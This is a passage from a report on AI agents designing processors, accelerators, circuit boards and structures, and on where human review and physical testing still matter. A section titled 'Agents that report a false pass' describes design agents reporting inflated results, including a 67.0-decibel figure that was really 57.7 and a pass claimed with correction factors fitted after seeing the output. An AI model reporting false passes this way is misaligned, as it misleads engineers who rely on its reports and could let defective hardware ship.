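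Scores also go out of date quickly, and validity and quality scores have risen faster than the number of working designs. On the photonics design tasks, the mean score rose from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.39 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra. Over all 26 tasks, the number of passes rose only from four to five. A slightly better model might turn many near misses into passes, or the remaining targets might be much harder than the ones already met. Agents have designed whole chips, and an AI system has produced a certified wind turbine foundation, so a low score under a two-hour limit doesn't show what a team could achieve with the same models.

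A company can estimate an agent's failure rate, p, on its own work by giving the agent some finished projects, without access to the grader, and counting the failures. The sample should include unusual projects as well as routine ones. On the offshore tasks, a sample of only routine jobs would have suggested a failure rate of 11%, but the rate for changed structures was 89%.

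## Chips and circuit boards designed by AI

Agents get much further with more than the two hours the photonics benchmark allowed. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe giving a 219-word requirement for a processor to the system of the same name, a set of AI agents made by their company, Verkor. In twelve hours, it produced several complete processor layouts without human intervention.

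The requirement was for a small processor core that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor must carry out). The core could average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and had a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. The agents had to compare it with Spike, a public simulator that computes the correct result of every RISC-V instruction. They wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote and tested the circuit one module at a time. They ran test programs on the whole processor and checked the results against Spike. Finally, they read the timing reports and revised the circuit to make it faster.

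The fastest layout, which does not include the cache memories, runs at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and performs about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Nobody could manufacture it as it stands, because the agents used ASAP7, an academic process design kit. Hsu points out in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* that ASAP7 only predicts what a 7-nanometre process would be like, and that clock speeds would change at a real factory. The Verkor paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the test programs the paper names are much smaller than Linux.

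Hsu also provides independent evidence that other people can achieve the result. Working alone with publicly available Claude models, Hsu produced four processor layouts in about two and a half hours for $9.80 of model use. The fastest reached 1.55 GHz, though these processors were simpler and had no multiplication instructions. All four passed 40 standard RISC-V tests, even when Hsu simulated the finished gates. However, Hsu compared only the simplest processor with Spike, and only by the number of instructions each executed. The other three had to match that processor, so a mistake in it could have spread to all of them unless the 40 tests caught it.

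Many open RISC-V designs are on the internet, and some engineers suspect that the language models saw them in training. Krishna and colleagues dismiss this suspicion. If it is correct, designing the processor was easier than creating an original design would be, and the success is weaker evidence of how often such a system gets a new design right.

### The jump bug

One of the errors that Design Conductor found and fixed shows what a good reference model can do. The agent compared every value that the processor wrote to its registers, the small storage slots inside it, with Spike's list. The third write should have put the value 3224 into register 2, but the processor put 300c into register 5. (These numbers and the addresses below are hexadecimal.) The agent turned the simulator's recording of 403 signals into a table and traced the error:

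1. The instruction at address 2008 jumps to address 2020, so the processor should skip everything in between.
2. A pipelined processor works on several instructions at once. It had already fetched the instruction at 200c when the jump took effect, and it should have discarded it, which engineers call flushing the pipeline.
3. The signal that announces a jump worked, but the flush did not, so the instruction at 200c carried on.
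4. That instruction adds 1000 to its own address and stores the result in register 5, which gives 300c.

The agent then corrected the flush and reran the tests. Its design proposal had described the flush, so the mistake was in the circuit code. A person reading the code might also have found the mistake, but Spike made that unnecessary. Other people had written Spike, so it was unlikely to contain the same mistake.

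This bug was also easy to expose, since almost any program contains a jump. A comparison with Spike tests a design only on the programs someone runs, and a fault as rare as the Pentium's division bug could go undetected through a great many of them.

### Limits missing from the requirement

Spike's list contains the right value for each instruction but sets no limit on how long the processor may take, so a processor that takes two cycles where one would do still passes every comparison. Krishna and colleagues found that when they left out the line about 1.5 cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a processor that was significantly slower at branches and at passing a result directly to the next instruction. When they included the line, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and met the limit. At 1.48 GHz, a processor averaging 1.5 cycles per instruction runs about 990 million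 instructions per second, while one averaging two cycles runs 740 million. Both would have the same clock speed on the data sheet and pass the same tests against Spike.

The analog circuits in Yoshioka's study had a similar problem with size. When the specification gave no maximum area, the agents drew layouts that were far too large, which design-rule checks do not detect. One clock generator shrank from 1.50 to 0.28 square millimetres after the agent was given a limit.

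Krishna and colleagues concluded that people have to write requirements for such a system very deliberately and in measurable terms. They also thought experienced architects would remain essential, partly because the models made some odd engineering judgments. In one case, an agent reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the chip, as if the circuit were a program that runs line by line. The timing reports led to a correction, but this took extra work.

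### Version 2.0

In May 2026 the same team published Design Conductor 2.0, the version that wrote its own specification for the language model accelerator. Starting from its page of instructions and a research paper on compressing a model's working memory, it designed an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units in 80 hours. The agents fitted the design to an FPGA and, as instructed, left connecting it to a physical board for later.

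Verification was the bottleneck. The agents simulated the accelerator with data from a real language model, but the team had few simulation servers. The only test that covered all 36 layers of the model used a context of 64 tokens (word fragments), though Krishna and colleagues wanted to run 32,000. That test could easily have missed errors that build up over a long text or appear only when a memory fills.

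The amount of human preparation varied widely between projects. A few lines were enough for a new adder. To add a feature to an existing network switch, the team wrote detailed instructions that specified even the width of a counter, because the new circuit had to fit other people's design. The system then finished in under four hours.

The cost model shows why Krishna and colleagues call human review "the major bottleneck". The 600 hours of review that the model justified for a chip would take one engineer 15 weeks, while the agents take 80 hours. A company that wants to keep pace with the agents could hire more reviewers, narrow what they review, or skip the review.

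### Tests on physical hardware

Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, used a physical FPGA board to develop a much more ambitious processor than Verkor's. Their processor can start three instructions per cycle and run them out of order. The researchers set the goals, suggested directions, approved work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design. The records for three of the improvements show 11 messages from a human to the coordinating agent, 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and four runs on the board.

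One proposed change made the processor faster in a trial that repeated the benchmark program ten times, but over 8,000 repetitions the changed processor took 10% more clock cycles. It ran slightly faster until repetition 237, then became slower and stayed that way, because a circuit that predicts whether a memory read should wait for earlier writes had become stuck on "wait". Every answer was still correct, so checking against the reference model did not detect the problem. A run on an FPGA board revealed it in under half an hour, including the time to prepare the FPGA, while the full simulation took almost four hours. One agent rejected the change based on two board runs, and another later found the cause. No human reviewer had to notice the slowdown, but someone had to decide that short trials were not enough.

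Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, kept the most detailed record of how reliable such an agent is. They worked with Claude for six months on an FPGA device that encrypts and signs data with methods meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Of the 232 tasks they logged, 71.6% succeeded. The success rate was 85% for documentation, 53% for synthesis and optimisation, and 50% for getting the design to work on the board. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent can observe. For example, it can read a simulation log but can't see that a register on the board still holds an old command.

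A developer reviewed every output before it went further, and about half of the edits the team tracked needed correction. Even so, a serious defect reached the hardware. The signing method produces candidate signatures until one stays within certain size limits. The circuit checked 256 numbers at a time, but its memory delivered the last one or two after the circuit had decided whether to accept the candidate, so a bad candidate could pass. A bad candidate passed only for one class of messages, on the fifth attempt, and the device then issued an invalid signature.

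The device passed all the standard test vectors, a fixed list of inputs with known answers, but none of them reached that case. Random messages did reach it, with the device's output checked against a reference program. After the repair, the device produced 301,343 signatures without a failure. By the 3/n rule, this puts the failure rate below about one in 100,000 for messages like those in the test.

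The reference program was not fully independent, because the agent also maintained it. The fixed test vectors protect against a misreading shared by the program and the circuit, because other people worked out the expected answers. The two tests together cover much more than either alone, but for weeks they missed a fault that blocked the connection to the host computer about once in 20 times, because the test software automatically recovered from it.

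### Agents that report a false pass

A design agent may also run a check badly and report success. Yoshioka's separate verification step caught several such reports. In one, an agent claimed a signal quality of 67.0 decibels for a converter that needed 60. Its extraction of the wiring had left out the interference between neighbouring wires, and the correct figure was 57.7. In another, an agent corrected the converter's output with factors it had calculated after seeing the result, and claimed a pass at 61.8. The real chip could not have obtained those factors. One logic block passed the layout-versus-schematic check with some of its wires unconnected.

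The verifier that caught these was another AI agent. This supports automatic checking, provided the checker doesn't rely on the designer's own reports. But every critical failure in the study occurred in a layout that had passed the standard layout checks. The verifier could find these failures only because Yoshioka had decided beforehand which other quantities mattered.

Agents from different companies can also make the same mistake. A Claude agent and a Gemini agent, working separately on two converters, each drew wiring that disturbed its converter's capacitors in the same way. Simulation with the extracted wiring revealed the mistake both times, but a second agent reviewing the drawings from general knowledge might well have missed it too.

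In an unsupervised run without such a protocol, the Gemini agent laid out its converter in 28.6 minutes with four agents working in parallel. The layout was clean, but the agent stopped with a simulated signal quality of 67.3 decibels, below its own target of 74.

### Designs sent to a factory

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a RISC-V processor and its software, designed by a group of AI agents under Hickey's direction. No human wrote any of the circuit code. Hickey submitted the chip to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one shared production run, and expects the chips in May 2027.

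The project relied on machine-checked proof where possible. In the version Hickey first submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuit elements that each store one bit) came from design files that the Lean proof checker had checked. Agents wrote the circuit code for the other 614. Equivalence checks confirmed that synthesis had preserved the circuit, but they did not show that the agents' code was correct. Hickey read the theorem statements and made the main design decisions but never read a proof.

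Hickey also reserved irreversible acts, such as submissions and purchases, for a human. The agents prepared each one up to the final click. The log contains seven that Hickey carried out and five that Hickey decided against. Macedo recommends this kind of checkpoint at the irreversible step. How much it protects depends on what the person examines before clicking, and Hickey spent at least 37 hours on the project in its last five days alone.

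A competition for beginners produced the largest group of designs. Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Silicon*, report on the AI Hardware Design League, in which students prompt a language model to write the circuit code and submit their prompts along with the design. In 2026, 22 of 108 teams finished. The two winning designs passed the layout checks without a violation and went to a factory, along with nine others that mentors and professional engineers had finalised. Mirfasihi and colleagues state that this does not show a language model autonomously designing a correct chip. The students could correct the code by hand if they documented it, and mentors helped them throughout.

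None of the projects described so far had measured a factory-made chip when it published its results. In the earlier Chip-Chat project, which Mirfasihi and colleagues cite, engineers designed a small chip in conversation with a language model and had it fabricated, but Hsu notes that the work needed extensive human guidance. Until chips from the more autonomous projects come back from the factory and are measured, the evidence that those projects' checks were good enough comes from simulations and FPGAs.

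### Redwood

*Redwood* (2026), a paper from the start-up Architect Labs, describes an accelerator for running language models in robots and other small devices. According to the paper, two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and an AI system produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the circuit, tests, formal proofs and firmware. The company says it can change the specification, verify the design again and load it onto hardware within 48 hours.

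An FPGA version of Redwood runs language models with billions of parameters. The headline comparison, 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, is between a projection for a factory-made Redwood and measurements of a real Nvidia module. Peddie, an industry analyst, calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in the report *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

The paper calls the design "production-worthy" and reports that every block reached 95% coverage. Coverage doesn't show whether the requirement was right, and the remaining 5% could include unusual cases where errors often go unnoticed. Part of the checking relied on the company's own formal engine, which outsiders can't inspect. Architect Labs also has an interest in a good result because it raised $24 million to sell this kind of design, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. The working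 FPGA version is a real achievement, but it is not evidence that a company could safely tape out without a review.

The November 2026 survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* treats Design Conductor 2.0 as the most direct example of AI agents designing an AI accelerator and finds that evaluation on such hardware is still scarce.

### Project Speedrun

Quilter's *Project Speedrun* describes a computer built on two circuit boards with 843 parts and 5,141 pins. Quilter's software placed the parts and routed the copper connections in 27 hours, and Sierra Circuits built the boards. Both booted Linux on the first attempt, and the memory, network, USB and display connections worked.

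Quilter did the layout of the computer's circuit boards, which comes after the schematic, the diagram that shows which pins connect to which. It did not design the computer from a written requirement. The boards follow a reference design from the chip maker NXP, so the choice of parts and most of the electrical design were already proven. A Quilter engineer prepared the design and the constraints, chose among the layouts the software produced, and cleaned up the result. The software had routed 98% of the connections, and the remaining work included the copper areas that distribute power.

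Quilter gives these figures for the human work:

| Board | Human hours with Quilter | Hours quoted for manual layout |
|---|---|---|
| Processor module | 26.5 | 190 |
| Baseboard | 12 | 238 |
| Total | 38.5 | 428 |

The 91% saving compares hours worked with the hours quoted for the job. Quilter describes the 38.5 hours worked both as cleanup and as total human work, so it isn't clear whether they include preparing the constraints. Even if preparation had taken another 40 hours, the saving would be over 80%.

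The first-time boot is harder to interpret. VentureBeat reports Quilter's claim that only about 10% of first board versions work correctly, which would make one success impressive. But Quilter sells a product meant to solve this problem, and a board based on a proven reference design should do better than average. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, one success in one attempt gives a two-thirds chance that a second attempt would succeed. Booting Linux also doesn't test whether a board interferes with a radio or survives ten years in a car.

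Quilter's chief executive told VentureBeat that the software handles boards with up to about 10,000 pins and signals up to about 10 GHz, but is not yet much help with the most advanced designs. The company has concentrated on test fixtures and evaluation boards, where failures cost little and quick delivery is valuable. That makes them a sensible place to reduce review, though the boards in Project Speedrun still had a human in the loop.

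### Who did what

The trials differ most in what people supplied at the start and what work they still had to do:

| Project | Supplied by people | Done by AI | Automatic checks | Hardware | Remaining human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor | 219-word requirement, manuals, tools | Circuit, tests, layout | Spike, timing analysis | None | None during the run |
| Design Conductor 2.0 (accelerator) | A page of instructions, research paper, reference software | Specification, circuit, tests, FPGA layout | Comparison with reference software | Board connection left for later | Review of the result |
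| Hsu's processors | Specifications of 50 to 100 lines | Circuit, tests, layout | Spike, 40 standard tests, gate-level simulation | None | None during the runs |
| Itoh and Kadomoto's processor | Simple starting processor, goals | Circuit, analysis, tests | Reference model, long board runs | FPGA | Setting direction, approving work, stopping |
| Park and colleagues' accelerator | Tasks, build reports, test results | Circuit, software, reference program | Standard vectors, random comparison | FPGA in operation | Review of every output |
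| Yoshioka's analog blocks | Specification, pass criteria, sometimes a reference design | Circuit, layout | Layout checks, simulation rerun by a second agent | None | Setting policy, occasional hints |
| Hickey's processor | Objectives, design decisions | Circuit, proofs, layout | Proof checker, equivalence checks | Submitted to a factory | Reading theorem statements, submitting |
| AI Hardware Design League | Basic processor, prompts | Circuit code | Simulation, timing and layout checks | 11 designs submitted | Corrections, mentoring, finalising |
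| Redwood | Specification by two architects | Circuit, tests, proofs, firmware | Coverage, formal engine, hardware tests | FPGA | None reported below the specification |
| Project Speedrun | Schematic, constraints | Board layout | Design-rule and physics checks | Two working boards | Choosing and cleaning up the layout |

Several of these were almost fully autonomous for the design steps they covered. None of the fully unattended runs ended in a mask purchase.

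### What a tape-out costs

Engineers can usually fix a mistake in an FPGA design in an afternoon by correcting the file and loading it again. Mistakes in a chip can be much more expensive, because a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars. Krishna and colleagues estimate that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. People often estimate that verification accounts for more than half of this.

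These figures allow a rough estimate of what a respin costs beyond the masks. If a project spends 400 million dollars over 24 months, each month costs about 17 million. A respin that keeps the team busy for two more months would cost about 33 million dollars in staff and tools, slightly more than a leading-edge mask set. The estimate is crude because spending varies over a project and part of the team would move to other work. It also leaves out lost sales.

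Krishna and colleagues predict that AI agents will let teams tape out the most complex chips in three to six months and let companies make chips for markets too small to justify one today. If this vendor's forecast is right, the cost of keeping a large team waiting will shrink, and the masks will make up more of the loss from an escaped error. Companies will also tape out more designs, each with its own chance of an error.

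Older manufacturing processes and shared production runs cost far less. A student chip on a shared run is a reasonable place to try a tape-out with little human review, as long as nobody depends on the chip. A failure would also show which errors the automatic checks miss.

### Where a human review still pays

There is a strong case for removing human review of a digital chip's circuit code when a good reference model exists. Spike caught the jump bug without human help. In Park and colleagues' project, a human reviewed every output and the standard tests passed, but only random comparison found the signing defect. If thousands of lines of code already match an independent reference on long random tests, an engineer would probably add little by reading them. The engineer's time is better spent on longer tests and a second reference.

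The same project is also the best argument against trusting an agent alone. Half of the agent's tracked edits needed a human correction, and on ten recorded occasions it gave a confident but wrong diagnosis. A better agent or more automatic tests might have caught these errors later, but nobody measured how many would have remained. Claude models have also improved since the team did this work in the first half of 2026.

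There is much stronger support for reviewing the requirement. Missing limits on speed and area each led to poor designs that passed the checks, and the accelerator's instructions told the agents to leave out error handling. An experienced engineer could look for such gaps in an afternoon. One of Yoshioka's standard prompts asks the agent to list anything that "passes DRC and LVS but could still make the chip fail" (DRC and LVS are the two layout checks). For an analog block, a human reviewer would list differences between individual transistors, interference through the power supply, and the pads, none of which Yoshioka's flow checked.

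The 5% first-silicon success rate in the Siemens survey shows that human review and automatic checking are both far from perfect for large chips. There is therefore reason to doubt that an agent's own checks would be enough, even if they found no errors.

The need for human review depends largely on whether anyone can correct the product later. Park and colleagues point out that signing devices stay in use for a decade or more and can't be patched remotely, so a defect shipped in silicon "is a recall, not a release". For such a device, or for a chip that controls a brake, an engineer should approve the tape-out after examining the requirement and what the tests left out. That would take days, whereas a full reading could take 15 weeks. Even a full month of one engineer's time, about 24,000 dollars at the rate used earlier, is less than a tenth of one percent of the price of a leading-edge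 mask set.

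## Loads, ground and wear that designers cannot control

Engineers design most of a chip's surroundings, but they don't design the ground under a building or control the weather around it, and the building's users change over the decades. Software can check the beams exactly, but only against someone's estimate of the loads.

### Variation in a chip and in the ground

Manufactured transistors vary, so chip factories measure test structures on their wafers and give designers process corners, which are simulation models for the extremes of what the factory will deliver. The slow and fast corners model transistors that switch about as slowly or as quickly as the factory allows. Timing software combines these corners with the highest and lowest permitted voltage and temperature, and checks that signals do not arrive too late in the slow cases or too early in the fast ones. The factory also tests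 its finished wafers and can reject any that fall outside the limits.

Corners don't cover differences between neighbouring transistors on one chip or how transistors slow down over years of use, so designers need further models or extra margin for both effects. But a factory can measure these effects on thousands of samples.

A foundation designer has far less data. Suppose a crew drills five boreholes, each 10 centimetres wide and 20 metres deep, on a site 40 metres square. They sample about 0.8 of the site's 32,000 cubic metres of soil, or one part in 40,000. Five randomly placed boreholes would have only a 6% chance of hitting a soft pocket five metres across. Geologists do better than random because they know how the local ground formed. Even so, an engineer quoted in *What is the observational method?*, a guide from the UK's Institution of Civil Engineers, calls any site investigation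 "only a snapshot".

### The reliability index

Engineers can put a number on this uncertainty by treating the strength R and the load S as quantities that vary. The structure fails if S exceeds R. If the two vary independently and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

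The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If a beam has a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100, in the same unit, and both have a standard deviation of 20, then β = 100 / √(20² + 20²) = 3.54. The probability of failure is about 2 in 10,000.

Suppose the true mean load is 120, because the tenants own more than the designer assumed. β falls to 2.83, and the probability of failure rises to about 2.3 in 1,000, more than eleven times as high. The design is the same, and a program that uses a mean of 100 will still report 2 in 10,000. Running the program again won't reveal the error, because the wrong number is one of its inputs.

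### Characteristic values and partial factors

Few engineers calculate β for an ordinary building. Most follow a code that builds the uncertainty into simple checks. One example is BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the standard that underlies the other European structural codes (the Eurocodes). The engineer starts from characteristic values, which have a set probability of being exceeded. The characteristic strength is typically the value that 95% of members exceed. The engineer then multiplies the loads by partial safety factors and divides the strength by another. The recommended factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the building's own weight, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as people and wind.

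The standard also gives a method for deriving a factor from β. Its target β for an ordinary building is 3.8 over 50 years, a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. To meet that target, the design load should be 0.7 × 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is 153 in the example. Dividing by a characteristic load of 100 gives 1.53, close to the standard's factor of 1.5. If the load's standard deviation were 10 instead of 20, the factor would be 1.27.

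More variable quantities need larger safety factors. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the factors for materials whose makers control quality more tightly. This could reduce the factor for a mill's steel but not the factor for wind loads, because quality control can't make the wind less variable.

The example shows how a partial-factor check responds to a wrong load. If the code's table gives the load as 100, the design load is 150. The characteristic strength is 200 − 1.645 × 20, or about 167, and the Eurocodes let engineers use the full characteristic strength of structural steel. The beam passes, with some strength to spare. A program that minimises weight would remove the spare strength by reducing the mean strength to 183, which lowers the characteristic strength to 150. The table gives the probability of failure for both beams:

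| Mean strength | True mean load 100 | True mean load 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 in 1,000 | 2.3 in 1,000 |
| 183 | 1.7 in 1,000 | 13 in 1,000 |

All four cases pass the check because it uses the table's load of 100 in each. The heavier beam with the wrong load is about as safe as the trimmed beam with the right load. The example is harsher than a real steel beam would be, since steel usually varies less than it assumes and codes usually set the table value for a variable load above the average.

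These numbers come from the first-generation Eurocodes. LNEC, Portugal's civil engineering laboratory, lists an amended second-generation EN 1990-1 as published on 18 March 2026, but BSI treats the first generation as the applicable standard in the UK until 30 March 2028.

### What the factors were calibrated on

According to EN 1990, most of the factors come mainly from "a long experience of building tradition" rather than from statistical analysis of measured loads and strengths. This means that the code writers chose values that reproduced designs known to have worked.

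Each country chooses some of the values used in these designs, and the calculated safety varies widely as a result. Markova, Sousa and colleagues, in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes*, found reliability indices from 2.9 to 6.8, which correspond to failure probabilities from about 2 in 1,000 to practically zero. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, found that the wind and snow maps of several countries give conservatively high loads, and that designs meet the reliability target only because of this. If an AI agent replaced the value from such a map with a more accurate local estimate, the structure would be less safe than the code intends.

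Ordinary buildings also contain a lot of steel that the code doesn't require. Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, studied 10,130 beams in 23 British buildings and calculated that they used an average of 40% of their permitted capacity. Many beams were bigger than they needed to be, mainly because contractors save labour by using a few standard sizes throughout a building. *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames* found that 36% of the steel mass was unused, mostly because engineers seemed reluctant to design beams above 80% of capacity.

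The extra steel protects against a load that somebody got wrong, because a beam at 40% of its capacity could carry two and a half times its design load before it reached the code's limit. Moynihan and Allwood call this steel surplus and say that it doesn't enhance safety, which is right for the loads the engineer wrote down. The protection is haphazard, because some beams in the same buildings were close to the limit. Still, the good record of ordinary buildings is probably due in part to steel that the safety factors never required, which an optimiser removes.

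Partial factors also don't account for human error. EN 1990 warns that the real frequency of failure depends heavily on it, so β doesn't indicate how often buildings actually fail. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose one design in 500 contains a gross error, and one in ten of those buildings fails. Errors alone would then cause 2 failures per 10,000 buildings, almost three times the target for all other causes. Several reviews of structural failures have concluded that human error causes most of them.

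The standard deals with mistakes through checking. Its guidance suggests that designers may check their own work on a farm building that people rarely enter. For an office, someone other than the designer should check the calculations, drawings and specifications, and for a grandstand or concert hall a separate organisation should do it. For that highest class, the standard normally recommends such measures over raising the load factors by 10%. If an agent designed an office and checked its own work, the building would therefore have the usual load factors but not the check by someone else that the guidance pairs with them.

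If people's slips cause most failures, automation that reduces slips could make buildings safer, even with less steel in them. Nobody knows yet whether it would, because there is no long record of AI-designed structures in use.

### Shapes trimmed to the limit

Topology optimisation software works out where to put material within a given space. It is older than language models, but AI agents now run it. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* describes agents using it on a floating wind turbine foundation. The resulting designs often look unlike anything in the building tradition that the safety factors come from.

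In *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory*, Maghazeh, Pillai and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of optimising an L-shaped beam whose load and stiffness varied at random. The first minimised the material and the average flexibility. The second also limited the probability that the stress would exceed the steel's yield strength, with a target of 1 in 1,000. The first design filled 26% of the available space and failed 15.8 times in 1,000 in simulation. The second filled 28%, with the extra material in the right places, and failed 1.2 times in 1,000, which was about 13 times less often but slightly above the target.

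Reliability sometimes requires much more material than this. In another of their examples, a rectangular beam needed about twice as much to cut its failure probability from 16% to 0.9%. But software can evidently design for reliability if someone specifies how the loads vary. Maghazeh and colleagues assumed known distributions, with a mean load of 55 newtons and a standard deviation of 20. For a real floor or coast, somebody has to supply those numbers, and an error in them would have the same effect as the wrong mean load in the first example.

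Slender shapes can also fail in ways that the usual calculation misses. A thin part under compression may buckle (suddenly bend sideways), and small imperfections can greatly reduce the load at which this happens. A lattice dome in Bucharest collapsed at an estimated 40% of the theoretical buckling load for a perfect dome. Imperfections can cut a thin cylinder's strength to a fifth. By comparison, EN 1990 suggests an allowance of only 5% to 15% for errors in the load model in most common cases. Codes have separate buckling rules for ordinary columns and panels, but a new shape may fall outside them.

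Optimisation can make this worse. Strength against one kind of buckling is wasted if another kind occurs first, so an optimiser tends to make several kinds occur at nearly the same load, where they can reinforce each other. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels, designed by an optimisation program, until they collapsed. Every final failure showed significant interaction between kinds of buckling, which the program's linear theory does not model. Five panels are a small sample, but physical tests of optimised shapes are scarce.

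Only some of the partial factors therefore clearly carry over to AI-made shapes. Snow is as heavy on an unusual roof as on an ordinary one, and steel from the same mill varies just as much, so the factors for those quantities still apply. The allowance for calculation errors is much less certain to apply, because engineers set it for shapes they had built and tested many times.

### Loads that the requirement leaves open

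An optimiser can also solve the wrong problem correctly. *Consequence-guided clarification* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows this with two springs that share a fixed amount of material. The best design for an even split of the load and the best design for a lopsided split are equally stiff under their own loads, so comparing those stiffnesses does not reveal that the load matters. Yet under one particular lopsided load, the design for the even split is more than three times as flexible as it should be.

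Yang and Wang then took 36 structural problems from research papers that left some detail open, such as the position of a load or the width of a support. They listed 134 plausible readings of these problems and optimised a design for each reading. In 26 of the 36 problems, the design for the most obvious reading was more than 5% too flexible under at least one other reading.

One method asks the problem's author about an open detail only if no available design works for all the remaining readings. It needed 105 questions, whereas asking about every open detail would have taken 188, not counting a few that it always asks. In one problem, the source left both the height and the width of the load unclear, and the best of the first few designs was 671% too flexible in its worst case. One answer about the height cut this to less than 0.1%, while an answer about the width made no difference.

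This method takes little effort to decide when an agent should stop and ask a person. However, Yang and Wang simulated the answers and wrote the list of readings themselves. The method covers only the readings on that list, so it would have flagged the archives on the office floor only if someone had thought to include them. The five-agent structural system described earlier uses a simpler safeguard. According to *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, it draws the structure with its supports and loads and waits for the user to confirm them before it runs the analysis.

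### Drilling, testing and inspecting

Designers can get some of the missing information only through physical measurement. EN 1990 lists tests that can supply it, including ground tests on site, wind tunnel tests, load tests on piles during construction, and measurements of how a finished structure bends and vibrates. When results come only after the design is finished, as with pile tests, the standard calls for conservative estimates that the later tests should confirm. It also calls for a prediction before each test, which makes a surprising result harder to dismiss.

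The floating foundation shows the limits of simulation. It passed its strength checks with 8.1% less steel than one designed by a large team of engineers. But its developers write that assessing breaking waves and slamming forces requires wave-basin tests or prohibitively expensive simulations, and that without a full-scale prototype nobody can claim the foundation would survive a typhoon. Their system can't arrange such experiments. The system's internal reviewer, which decides when a design is good enough, was calibrated on 11 existing floating projects, so it too relies on past practice, which is limited for floating foundations.

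Designers also cannot control wear, which builds up over decades. Repeated loading can crack steel at stresses far below its strength, a process called fatigue. The foundation's fatigue calculation used a safety factor of 3 on a 25-year life, so the calculated life has to be at least 75 years. Inspection can replace some of this margin. EN 1990's target reliability indices for fatigue range from 1.5 to 3.8, depending on how easily people can inspect and repair the part and how well it tolerates damage. An index of 1.5 corresponds to a failure probability of about 7%, roughly 900 times the probability at 3.8. A designer may accept the higher probability only if someone will look for cracks and repair them, which no check at the design stage can guarantee.

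### The observational method

On difficult ground, engineers sometimes continue designing during construction. Karl Terzaghi and Ralph Peck introduced this approach, the observational method, in 1948, and Peck described it fully in his 1969 lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics*. Peck thought it wasteful to cover uncertainty about the ground with a large safety factor, and dangerous to rely on experience of similar sites. Engineers using the observational method instead measure how the ground behaves as work proceeds and change the design to suit. Peck warned against doing this without a plan of action for every unfavourable situation that the measurements might reveal.

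Eurocode 7, the European code for foundations and other ground works, made these conditions part of its rules. According to *Observational method* (2019), the designer must set limits of acceptable behaviour before construction, assess the range of possible behaviour, and plan the monitoring and contingency actions. The readings must come early enough for the contingency actions to work.

ICE describes three versions of the method:

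- Start with a design for the most probable ground conditions, with reinforcement planned in case the ground is worse.
- Start with a conservative design, with a cheaper alternative ready in case the ground is better.
- Start with a design that everyone accepts and update it continually from the measurements.

Builders used the last of these on the western ticket hall of London's Tottenham Court Road station. Instruments measured how far the excavation walls moved, and engineers used the readings to correct the soil properties in their model, a step called back analysis. By the third stage of digging, the walls had moved less than predicted, so the team left out the lowest level of struts. This saved four weeks and £715,000.

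Much of this work suits software. According to ICE, machine learning now allows back analysis as soon as readings arrive. *2nd generation of Eurocode 7* (Schweckendiek and Korff, 2026) argues that the method fits probabilistic calculation especially well, because each measurement can update the estimated probability of failure. If movement reaches a trigger level, a program can stop the digging and call for the prepared struts sooner than engineers could meet to decide.

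The starting design determines how much depends on the automatic system. If the builders start with a conservative design and the sensors fail, they can carry on as planned and lose only a possible saving. If they start with a design based on the most probable conditions, a missed reading can mean that nobody installs the struts in time. An automated process is therefore much easier to justify with the conservative design. Neither design helps if the ground or structure fails without enough movement beforehand to give a warning.

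### Sensors, rules and people

Several of these tasks need people only for manual work, such as drilling boreholes and attaching instruments, which isn't design review. Once engineers have chosen what to measure and set the limits, sensors and fixed rules can do the monitoring, probably better than a tired engineer with a spreadsheet. A person can then be on the loop during routine digging.

Choosing what to measure is harder to automate. Tony O'Brien, a geotechnical engineer quoted by ICE, says the method needs "some engineers who truly understand the material" and warns that too many instruments can distract from the important readings. Another engineer in the same guide would monitor everything, because the data help future projects. These are practitioners' opinions, and nobody seems to have compared an agent's choice of instruments with an expert's. A wrong choice is like a wrong specification,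 because every reading can stay within its limits while the ground moves somewhere without a sensor. On Ariane 5, a unit with a perfect record similarly failed under conditions that its tests had left out.

There are also strong reasons for a person to approve the removal of a planned safety measure, such as the lowest level of struts. Workers in the excavation bear the risk while the client and contractor get the saving, and the decision rests on a model engineers have just adjusted to fit a few weeks of readings. An engineer with an hour can ask whether the next stage differs from the last, for example because of a new soil layer, heavy rain or a crane parked at the edge. A program can check for each of these if someone has listed it and a sensor can detect it.

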